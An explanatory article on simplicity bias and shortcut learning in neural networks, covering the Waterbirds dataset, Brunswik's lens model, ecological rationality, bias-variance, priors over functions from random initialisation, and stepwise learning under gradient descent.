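# Simple Rules in Learned Models and Their Fit to the Environment

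## What simple rules and environmental fit mean

In machine learning, a computer program finds a rule from examples instead of a person writing the rule. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the given ones. Many different rules can match the same examples, and trained systems often learn a simpler one than their designers intended. The simpler rule may rely on one telltale property of the input, a local pattern, or a collection of narrow tricks that together cover most cases. Whether that matters depends on where the system will be used, since a crude rule can work well in the environment that produced it and fail in a slightly different one. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people and animals since the 1930s, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

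### A classifier that reads the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that still uses the dataset, reports 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. A rule that used only the background could therefore classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly.

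Designers usually check a trained model with held-out testing, which means measuring its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. If those examples come from the same source as the training examples, statisticians call the test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network of the period, that got every training image right. On new images, it scored 97.3% when they weighted the four combinations of bird and background as in the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst combination.

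The test images contain equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background, so the background carries no information about the bird, and a model that used only the background would score 50%. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the training environment and the environment of use. Here, "environment" means the source of the cases a model is given, described by how the properties of the input relate to the right answers.

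The 60% also shows that the network had learned something about birds, because a network that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong. When the team stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7% and average accuracy was 93.8%, close to the 0% and 95% expected from using only the background. The low accuracy on waterbirds over land may not be due to the background alone, though. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, and a network that favored the more common answer would also do badly on this group.

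*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a model could follow by the data they work on. Only some rules fit the training data, and those that fit it but fail an i.i.d. test are overfitted. Shortcuts are rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail on systematically different data, while the intended rule works on both. In the paper's toy example, a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) passes the i.i.d. test. When the experimenters moved the objects, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position.

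*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives one formal definition that covers several older names for the phenomenon, including "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. The definition relies on somebody's intentions, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. Classifying birds by the background is a shortcut if the designers care about birds wherever they appear, but for someone who only needs to sort pictures from the 95% source, it is a simple rule with a 5% error rate.

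The star and moon pictures fit a position rule and a shape rule equally well, so the preference for position came from the learner. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well is called inductive bias. Architecture is one source of it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

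Every learner needs such a preference. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by counting yes/no functions of seven yes/no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations. If a learner is shown the answers for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) agree with those answers and differ on the rest. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

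### Measures of simplicity

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simple functions. Paren (2026) reviews definitions of "simple" in *Sometimes less is more* and finds at least seven in use, with no consensus. The most important measures of simplicity fall into four families.

The oldest measure of simplicity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute this in general, so researchers use a substitute. Mingard and colleagues list a function's outputs in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones and run a Lempel-Ziv compressor over it. The compressor builds a dictionary of the substrings it finds, which needs few words if the string is repetitive. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains that the measure is based on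 the number of words in this dictionary.

A second family of measures is based on how rapidly the output fluctuates. *Neural Redshift* (2024) breaks a function into waves and averages their sizes, weighted by frequency, so a smoothly varying function scores low. Total variation, which adds up all the rises and falls of the output, measures much the same thing.

Sensitivity measures how simple a function on strings of symbols is. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and its average sensitivity is the average of that number over all inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) treats a preference for low sensitivity in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as the counterpart of other networks' preference for low frequencies.

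The last family skips the function's form and asks how easily a learner picks it up. Paren, following earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, calls this availability and separates it from predictivity, the share of examples in which a feature gives the right label:

$$\alpha = P\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(f(x))\big)$$

Here *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and *f(x)* is the value of the feature. In the bird data, the background has a predictivity of 0.95 and the species has a predictivity of 1, because the species determines the label. A network that relies on the background anyway presumably does so because the background is more available.

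These measures can disagree about the same pair of functions. Consider three functions of twenty yes/no inputs, which have about a million possible combinations.

| Function | Shortest description | Average sensitivity | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last input | a short sentence | 1 | 1/2 |
| Parity: "yes" if an odd number of inputs are "yes" | a short sentence | 20 | 1/2 |
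| Irregular table: "yes" on a randomly chosen sixteenth of the combinations | about 350,000 bits | about 2.3 | 1/16 |

Parity is much simpler than the irregular table by description length. But it has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input always changes the answer, so the table is much simpler by that measure. Entropy, which is low when nearly all the answers are the same, ranks the table as simpler than the copying rule, while the other two measures rank the copying rule as simpler. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) notes that the copying rule's output string, 010101..., has maximum entropy but very low complexity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) adds that its sensitivity is also very low.

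Parity also shows that a rule can be short to describe but hard to learn. Paren uses a version in which only half of the inputs count and the learner must discover which half. Theorists have proved that this version is hard to learn, and it gets harder as the number of inputs grows. The difficulty also depends on the learner, so availability is a property of the feature and the learner together. In Paren's experiments, transformers handled noisy features better but had trouble with long parities, while multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, showed the opposite trend.

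Paren expects the measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions, and the 2022 paper on transformers found that sensitivity correlated with its other measures across 200,000 randomly drawn models. That is probably good enough for informal discussion, but not for a theorem. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters, given long enough inputs, has some input on which no single flip changes the answer. A rule that copies the first bit has no such input, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. By this standard the rule should be effectively unlearnable, yet its average sensitivity is tiny and transformers learn it easily at practical input lengths.

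A preference for simplicity is not an advantage in itself. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers learn from noisy inputs with correct labels. The best predictor from noisy inputs is often less sensitive to input changes than the true function, and the transformers learn that predictor instead of the true function.

### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way to describe a judge and an environment in the same terms. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains it with the example of a judge deciding on bail. The judge cannot yet observe whether the defendant will abscond, but can observe cues such as the defendant's age, the offence and ties to the community. Brunswik drew the cues as rays that spread out from the outcome on one side and converge on the judgment on the other,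 as light does through a lens.

A cue's validity is how well it predicts the outcome in a given environment, which Brunswik measured as a correlation. Its utilisation is how strongly the judgment depends on it. Achievement is the correlation between judgments and outcomes over many cases. Later researchers split it into parts with the lens model equation. No cue is perfectly reliable. For example, some defendants with a permanent home abscond, and many without one do not. Cues also overlap, so a judge who lacks information on community ties may fall back on age. Brunswik thought this swapping of one cue for another was central to how organisms cope.

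A learned model fits the same diagram, with the true label as the outcome, the features as cues and the model's output as the judgment. Suppose half of 1,000 bird photographs show waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 900 of them. The background's validity is 0.9 when measured as the share of correct answers, or 0.8 as a correlation. A model that answers from the background alone gets 900 right. In a second collection of the same size and balance, the background matches only 500 times, so its validity is 0.5 and its correlation is zero. The model uses the background exactly as before but gets only 500 right, because the change is entirely on the environment's side of the lens.

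Real models usually mix cues. Suppose another model follows the background in 80% of images and reads the bird correctly in the remaining 20%. It scores 92% on the first collection and 60% on the second. Measuring its utilisation of the background takes some care. Counting how often its answer agrees with the background gives 98% in the first collection and 90% in the second, which looks like a change in the model even though the model is the same. A steadier measure is how often the answer changes when the background is swapped and the bird is left in place, which is 80% of images in both collections.

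### Two meanings of ecological validity

Brunswik's own name for cue validity was "ecological validity", which he used for a property of a cue in an environment, not of an experiment. Most people now use the phrase to mean, roughly, the realism of a test or experiment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them.

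Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who spent much of his career developing Brunswik's ideas, strongly disliked the change. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) argues that the later usage confuses cue validity with representative design, Brunswik's separate principle that researchers may generalise only to the kinds of situations and people they have sampled. Hammond complained that psychologists followed this principle for people but ignored it for situations. For example, they would ask several hundred people to judge one stranger's character, then draw conclusions about how well people judge strangers in general. In his view, calling an experiment ecologically valid because it resembles the "real world" does not solve this problem, because nobody has said what the real world consists of.

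*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) surveyed later uses of the term and agreed with Hammond. It found no agreed definition and no agreed way to tell whether a study qualifies, and it recommends that researchers name the particular context they care about. The encyclopedia entry is less critical of the changed vocabulary, on the grounds that ideas evolve and a shift in meaning is not a fault in itself. That seems right about the word, but it doesn't answer Hammond's main complaint. A claim of realism is empty until someone specifies which cases the results should cover and how the cues behave in them.

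Waterbirds shows how different the two meanings are. Its images of birds pasted onto stock scenery are not realistic, but the validity of the background as a cue is known exactly, which would rarely be true of field photographs. Brunswik would have objected to the balanced test set. Dhami and colleagues report that he disliked experiments that pair every value of one variable equally often with every value of another, because this destroys the correlations the organism has adapted to. Balancing birds and backgrounds does the same. It is an effective way to find out which cue a network uses, but it does not estimate how often the network will be wrong in a real marsh or forest.

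### Heuristics and ecological rationality

If a rule's worth depends on its environment, it makes little sense to judge the rule in isolation. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, took this view of human decisions in the 1950s. People lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. In 1956 he added that organisms can choose by simpler means because of properties of the environments they must adapt to. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues in the ABC Research Group built a research programme on this idea, called ecological rationality. In *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) state its central claim that strategies are not rational or irrational in themselves, and that their success depends on how well they fit the structure of the environment.

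Most of these strategies are heuristics. Hertwig and colleagues take their definition from Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier: a heuristic is a strategy that "ignores part of the information" in order to decide faster, with less effort or more accurately than a complex method would. By this definition, every rule that uses only the background is a heuristic, whether or not it ever fails. It is a shortcut only if the designers care about conditions in which it fails.

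Much of the research has tried to identify the environmental structures that favour simple rules, because "fit" would explain nothing if it meant only that a rule had happened to work. Hertwig and colleagues list the predictability of the outcome, the amount of data available, the overlap between cues, and whether one cue outweighs all the others together. The last condition suits a rule such as take-the-best, which decides on a single cue. As early as 1974, Dawes and Corrigan showed that a formula giving every cue the same weight can, under some conditions, predict better than one whose weights are fitted to the data.

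The philosopher Kim Sterelny has objected that such results come from passive environments. He argues that rules of thumb may be fine for catching a ball but will go wrong against a liar, who has reason to exploit them. Hertwig and colleagues answer that opponents make the world less predictable, and that, other things equal, simple rules do better relative to complex ones as uncertainty grows. This answer has some force when an opponent's behaviour is merely hard to predict, but less when the opponent knows which cue the rule relies on and can fake it.

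### Bias and variance

Why should throwing information away ever improve a prediction? The standard explanation splits a learner's expected error into parts. Let *f(x)* be the true value for an input *x*, and let observed values *y* scatter around it with variance σ². A learner given a training set *D* predicts *ĝ_D(x)*. Another training set from the same source would have led to a somewhat different prediction, and *ḡ(x)* is the average prediction over all such sets. Then

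$$E\big[(y-\hat g_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{(f(x)-\bar g(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat g_D(x)-\bar g(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is how far off the learner is on average, and variance is how much its answer depends on which examples it happened to see. (This "bias" is an error, and differs from inductive bias, which is a preference.)

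Suppose the true value is 10, the noise variance is 1, and four teams each collect their own training set. A simple learner predicts 7, 7, 9 and 9. Its average prediction is 8, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1. Adding the noise variance gives an expected squared error of 6. A flexible learner predicts 7, 7, 13 and 13. Its average prediction is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its expected squared error is 10. The simple learner therefore has the lower error despite its bias. With four times as much data, variance typically falls to about a quarter. The simple learner's error would then be 5.25 and the flexible learner's 3.25, so the flexible learner would have the lower error.

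The formula applies to one input at a time, but the overall error also depends on how often each kind of input appears, so a change of environment can change it. A rule that classifies birds by the background has a very large bias on birds shown outside their usual habitat. These birds make up only 5% of the Waterbirds training images, so the mistake adds little to the training error, but they make up half of the test images.

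Neural networks don't fit the classical picture well. They often have many more parameters than training examples and can represent almost any function, so they should have very high variance. Mingard and colleagues argue that variance arises because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. A learner without a strong preference can fit the same data with many different complex functions, and it settles on a different one each time it is trained. A network with a strong enough preference for simple functions would avoid this problem while still being able to express complex ones.

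## Why randomly initialised networks favour simple functions

Training starts from a network whose weights, the parameters that scale the signals between its units, are random numbers. This network already computes a function, because it returns an output for any input. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and many settings can give the same one. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis call this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. If some functions take up far more of the space of weights than others, random weights are more likely to produce those functions before the network has seen any data.

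That preference can be written as a probability. Let *P*<sub>par</sub>(Θ) be the distribution from which the random weights Θ come, and let 𝒩(Θ) be the function that the network computes with those weights. Then

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal N(\Theta)=f\big]\,P_{\mathrm{par}}(\Theta)\,d\Theta$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the weights produce *f* and 0 otherwise, so *P(f)* is the chance that random weights produce *f*. Statisticians call *P(f)* a prior because it gives the probability of each function before training.

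A network with a single unit can be worked out by hand. It takes one input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if *wx + b* is positive and "no" otherwise. It can compute four functions: always "yes", always "no", copy the input, and reverse the input. If *w* and *b* are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, each constant function has probability 3/8, while copying and reversing each have probability 1/8. The constants are more likely because *b* contributes to the outputs for both inputs, which makes them more likely to match.

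### A bound from random programs

The general theory starts from an older result about computer programs. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of *L* bits has probability 2<sup>−L</sup>, so an output with a short program turns up far more often than one that needs a long program. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that on a universal computer the probability of an output is 2<sup>−K</sup>, up to a constant factor, where *K* is the output's Kolmogorov complexity.

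A neural network is not a universal computer, so Levin's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker version for ordinary input-output maps, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues applied it to networks:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here *K(f)* is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, usually the Lempel-Ziv measure. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map and the complexity measure, but not on *f*.

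The bound holds only under certain conditions. The map must be much simpler than its typical outputs. Networks meet this condition because "fill in the weights and run every input" is a short recipe, while a typical function of *n* yes/no inputs takes about 2<sup>n</sup> bits to write down. There must also be many functions and many more weight settings than functions, and the map must be nonlinear. The map must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compressor even though a short program generates them. Valle-Pérez and colleagues call this the least understood condition, and they support it with empirical evidence, having found no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

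The bound only limits how probable a complex function can be, so a map that made every function equally likely would also satisfy it. The team therefore measured the bias by drawing up to 10<sup>10</sup> random weight settings for a small network with seven yes/no inputs and counting how often each function appeared. A function's frequency was roughly proportional to one over its rank, which extrapolates to probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude. Under that law, the most common function would appear about once in 89 draws, compared with about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> if all functions were equally likely.

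Some simple functions are nevertheless rare. A 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues describes a function of five inputs whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. This function never appeared in 10<sup>8</sup> samples.

### An experiment that weakens the bias

Sampling shows that the bias towards simple functions exists, but not that it is the reason trained networks do well on new examples. Testing that requires changing the bias and seeing whether performance changes too. Earlier work mostly used ReLU networks, whose bias barely changes with the choice of initial weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint, instead used tanh units, which pass their summed input through an S-shaped curve. The bias of tanh networks depends on the spread of the initial weights, σ<sub>w</sub>.

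When the initial weights have a large spread (σ<sub>w</sub>), each layer magnifies small differences between inputs. After enough layers, two inputs that differ in one place get unrelated outputs, and the network's behaviour starts to look random. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. The preprint shows that every function becomes equally likely in the limit of infinite width, depth and spread. With σ<sub>w</sub> = 1, the prior closely resembles that of a ReLU network.

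The main experiment used networks of 10 layers, each 40 units wide, with seven yes/no inputs. Such a network can express all 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. The team estimated the prior from 10<sup>8</sup> random weight settings for each spread. They chose target functions of varying complexity, trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

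On simple targets, the networks with σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ<sub>w</sub> = 8. Their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds did badly. A learner with no preference among the functions that fit performed at chance at every level of complexity. With σ<sub>w</sub> = 1, the function found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the networks with σ<sub>w</sub> = 8 typically found one more complex than the target.

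### Why an enormous preference can still be too weak

The networks with σ<sub>w</sub> = 8 were not short of simplicity bias in the ordinary sense. Mingard and colleagues estimate that they produced the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as often as the average function. The reason this did not help is that complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions, so the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If each one has a probability proportional to 2<sup>−αK</sup>, the chance of getting some function of complexity *K* is

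$$P(K)\;\propto\;2^{K}\times 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

There are 2<sup>100</sup> times as many functions with a complexity of 120 bits as with a complexity of 20 bits. If α = 1, each 20-bit function is 2<sup>100</sup> times as probable as each 120-bit one, so the network is equally likely to produce either complexity. If α = 0.8, each 20-bit function is only 2<sup>80</sup> (about 10<sup>24</sup>) times as probable, so the network produces 120-bit functions about a million times as often as 20-bit ones.

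The measured priors fit this account. *P(K)* was nearly flat for σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 and rose steeply with complexity for σ<sub>w</sub> = 8. The central finding is therefore about how strong the preference for simple functions has to be. A function's prior probability has to fall with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows. Too strong a preference would presumably also do harm, by preventing networks from learning complex targets, but the team could not make the bias much stronger and so did not test this.

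Training then removes the functions that disagree with the data. Let ε(*f*) be the share of all inputs on which *f* gives the wrong answer. The chance that *f* fits *m* random training examples is about (1 − ε(*f*))<sup>m</sup>, so a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. Multiplying this chance by the prior predicts how often a trained network should end up with *f*. Mingard and colleagues did this calculation for groups of functions of similar complexity, and the predictions closely matched what their trained networks learned at both spreads. The random weights therefore seem to determine much of the outcome, although researchers still disagree about how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from the optimiser.

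In another test, the team used 100 training examples and excluded every function above a maximum complexity. The learner with no preference did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as they raised the limit. The error of the σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 networks hardly changed, because they seldom chose the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

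The networks' bias towards simple functions does not make those functions more likely to be true. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, averaged over all possible yes/no targets, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any unseen input, half of the targets that agree with the training answers give "yes" and half give "no", so any guess is right for half of them.

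A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. The loss on each complex target can be tiny, since nearly all targets are complex, but it can also be large enough to notice. The preprint reports that networks can do worse than chance on parity, the function that changes its answer whenever any one input flips. A learner that expects similar inputs to have the same answer will tend to get parity wrong. The theorem is in effect a mathematical version of the claim in ecological rationality that no strategy is good in itself.

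Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over targets that are nearly all random noise, unlike those in the real world. At most a fraction 2<sup>1−k</sup> of strings of a given length can be shortened by *k* bits or more, so the chance of shortening a random list of labels by at least 20 bits is less than one in 500,000.

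Real labels can be compressed far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a probability *p*, recording that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right. The total also includes the bits needed to store the network. The labels of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, still took well under the number of bits expected for random labels, as did the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

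They also found signs that different kinds of data share the same sort of simplicity. They turned rows from tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks, which are built to exploit the layout of photographs, predicted the labels well even though these images had no meaningful layout. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, strongly favoured short repeating patterns when its weights were still random.

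This is a good answer to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose learning is impossible. But a dataset can be highly compressible because of a cue that its designers want the model to ignore. Recording the 4,795 labels in the Waterbirds training set one by one takes 4,795 bits. Someone who can see the backgrounds needs only about 1,370 bits, enough to list the 240 birds that appear in the wrong habitat.

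### Wilson's case for soft preferences

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the Goldblum paper, takes the argument beyond neural networks. He contrasts two ways of stopping a learner from fitting noise. One forbids complex functions altogether. The other, a "soft inductive bias", allows every function but prefers some to others. Wilson argues that the soft bias is better and explains why networks with more parameters than examples can still predict well.

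The main example is a polynomial, a curve of the form *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*² and so on. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

$$\text{loss}=\text{misfit}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

If the points lie on a straight line, a 15th-order polynomial could pass through them all in many ways, but the straight line has the smallest penalty. If the data need higher-order terms, the learner can still use them, with a larger penalty. Wilson compared this learner with a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the better of the other two in every case.

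A 150th-order version of the polynomial could also fit pure noise perfectly, yet it still recovered simple patterns when they were present. In a well-known 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, image networks learned completely random labels, which many researchers took to mean that deep learning needed a new theory of generalisation. Wilson replies that, by the same reasoning, this polynomial would need a new theory too.

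The formal part of the argument is a bound that has been around for decades. For a rule *h* with training error *R̂(h)* and a description of *K(h)* bits, chosen using *n* examples, the true error *R(h)* satisfies

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule that compresses to 800 bits has a true error at most 7.5 percentage points above its training error. For a rule of 80,000 bits the margin is 74 points, which is useless. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network gets a good guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson cites a 2022 result that puts the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

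The bound does not explain why training finds a compressible rule, because it holds for any prior fixed in advance, even one unrelated to how the network learns. Part of Wilson's answer is that larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias. Wilson suggests that as networks grow, solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights take up a larger share of the space, and these solutions tend to be simple. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, where larger versions more strongly favoured simple number sequences. Valle-Pérez and colleagues, however, expected the prior to change little with the number of parameters once a network can express every function. The two groups measure different things, so they could both be right. Wilson acknowledges that it is still unclear why size should strengthen the bias.

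### Objections to the evidence

The finding that the prior cancels the growth in the number of functions depends on the measure of complexity. The Lempel-Ziv measure changes with the order in which the inputs are listed, and it exaggerates differences among very complex strings. Mingard and colleagues found the same broad contrast between the two kinds of network when they measured complexity by entropy and by the length of the shortest logical formula, so the contrast is probably not an artefact of the Lempel-Ziv measure.

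The evidence from images is weaker. The team trained wider networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and again found that networks with a larger weight spread did worse on new images. For MNIST they also measured complexity as the share of images that have a close neighbour with a different answer. This measures a kind of sensitivity rather than description length, so the experiment cannot show whether the prior falls as 2<sup>−K</sup>.

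The *Peer Review File* published with the article shows that one anonymous referee never accepted the setting. This referee called a 10-layer network on seven yes/no inputs "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title limited to that setting. The authors compared their set-up to the Ising model, a deliberately crude model of a magnet that physicists use because it captures the essentials. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave similar results, and added a test with 128 inputs. In that test, ordinary networks still generalised on simple targets, but networks with a slightly larger weight spread did not generalise at all. The authors eventually changed the title from the preprint's question of whether networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor to a statement that they do, instead of narrowing it as the referee had proposed.

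Another referee doubted that the question was still open, because existing theory can already calculate the error of infinitely wide networks. The authors replied that this theory calculates how well a network's bias matches a given task, but does not explain why the two match so often. The referee accepted this answer and recommended publication.

The 128-input test and the image experiments support the paper's position on size, since they make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to seven inputs. They cannot establish the exact cancellation, because nobody can measure *P(K)* across all the functions of a large network. The paper also limits its claim to why networks generalise at all. It suggests that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, came from other biases that training introduces.

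The assumption that real-world targets are simple is harder to test. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images vary along only about 15 dimensions, although each has 784 pixels. They also suggest that the success of neural networks in the sciences tells us something about the structure of nature. That inference is circular if nature's simplicity is also used to explain the success. The compression results avoid this circularity because the length of an encoding doesn't depend on how it was found. But they come from datasets that people had already collected for prediction, which may be simpler than most. Another difficulty is philosophical, and the preprint takes it from Tom Sterkenburg's work. A suitable choice of programming language can make any string simple, so the claim that the world is simple has to mean that it is simple in a language that suits the learner.

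### Limits for a particular trained model

In this theory, a function is a list of answers on a fixed set of inputs. For the image experiments, that set is the training and test images. Two rules that agree on all of those images count as the same function, even if they disagree everywhere else. In the pictures of stars and moons, the position rule and the shape rule give identical answers as long as the objects stay in their usual corners, so both rules have the same *P(f)*.

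The error bounds have the same limitation, because they cover only new cases from the source of the training data. The rule that classifies birds by their background has a short description and makes few training errors, so its error bound is low, but that bound does not cover the balanced test images.

For a network of realistic size, nobody knows how to calculate which rule would have the higher prior probability if the inputs also included birds in unusual places. Even a known probability would describe many random starting points, and in the seven-input experiment 1,000 starts led to many different functions. Finding out which rule a particular network has learned requires testing it on inputs where the candidate rules disagree.

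## Why gradient descent learns simple patterns first

A network's random starting weights already favour some functions over others. Training adds another bias because it changes the weights gradually and fits some patterns in the data sooner than others. Gradient descent, the basic training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the training error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at each step. Under some conditions, networks trained with either method learn the patterns in a dataset one after another, starting with those that are simple in a precisely defined sense.

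### A network with two linear layers

The easiest case to solve is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. It multiplies the input by one matrix and the result by another, so it can compute only linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out how this training proceeds in 2014.

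Suppose the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the correct outputs are 4*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. These data have one component that links the first input to the first output with a strength of 4, and another that links the second input to the second output with a strength of 1. Real data rarely separate this cleanly, but the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, rewrites any table of input-output correlations as a sum of such links, each with its own strength *s*.

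Let *a* and *b* be the weights that carry one component through the two layers, so that σ = *ab* is the amount of it that the network has learned. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab),\qquad \frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

σ grows slowly at first because its growth rate has σ as a factor. Growth then speeds up and stops when σ reaches *s*. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/*s*, with a small correction for the starting value. If both components start at σ = 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final value at time 1.04, when the weak one is still below 1% of its own. The weak one reaches half its final value at time 3.45.

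In between, the error hardly changes. At time 2 the network computes almost exactly 4*x*<sub>1</sub> and nearly ignores the second input. The weights are then close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some change to the weights would still reduce the error. A component at exactly zero would never grow, and one near zero grows very slowly at first.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares this with spectral gradient descent, which splits each update into components in the same way but sets all their strengths to 1 before applying the update. Both weights then grow at a constant speed, so σ = *t*² until it reaches *s*, which takes a time proportional to √*s*. The weak component now finishes first, after 1 unit of time, while the strong one needs 2.

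| Time | Gradient descent, *s* = 4 | Gradient descent, *s* = 1 | Spectral, *s* = 4 | Spectral, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

The two methods use different units of time, so the table compares the order of learning, not the speed. Gradient descent passes through a stage where the network uses only one component (in matrix terms, it has rank one). Spectral gradient descent has no such stage because it learns both components together from the start.

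### Adding one unit at a time

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this stepwise growth to other kinds of network. They measure a function's simplicity by the number of units an architecture needs to express it. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. At each stage, a ReLU network learns a function with more kinks, and an attention model learns one that needs more heads.

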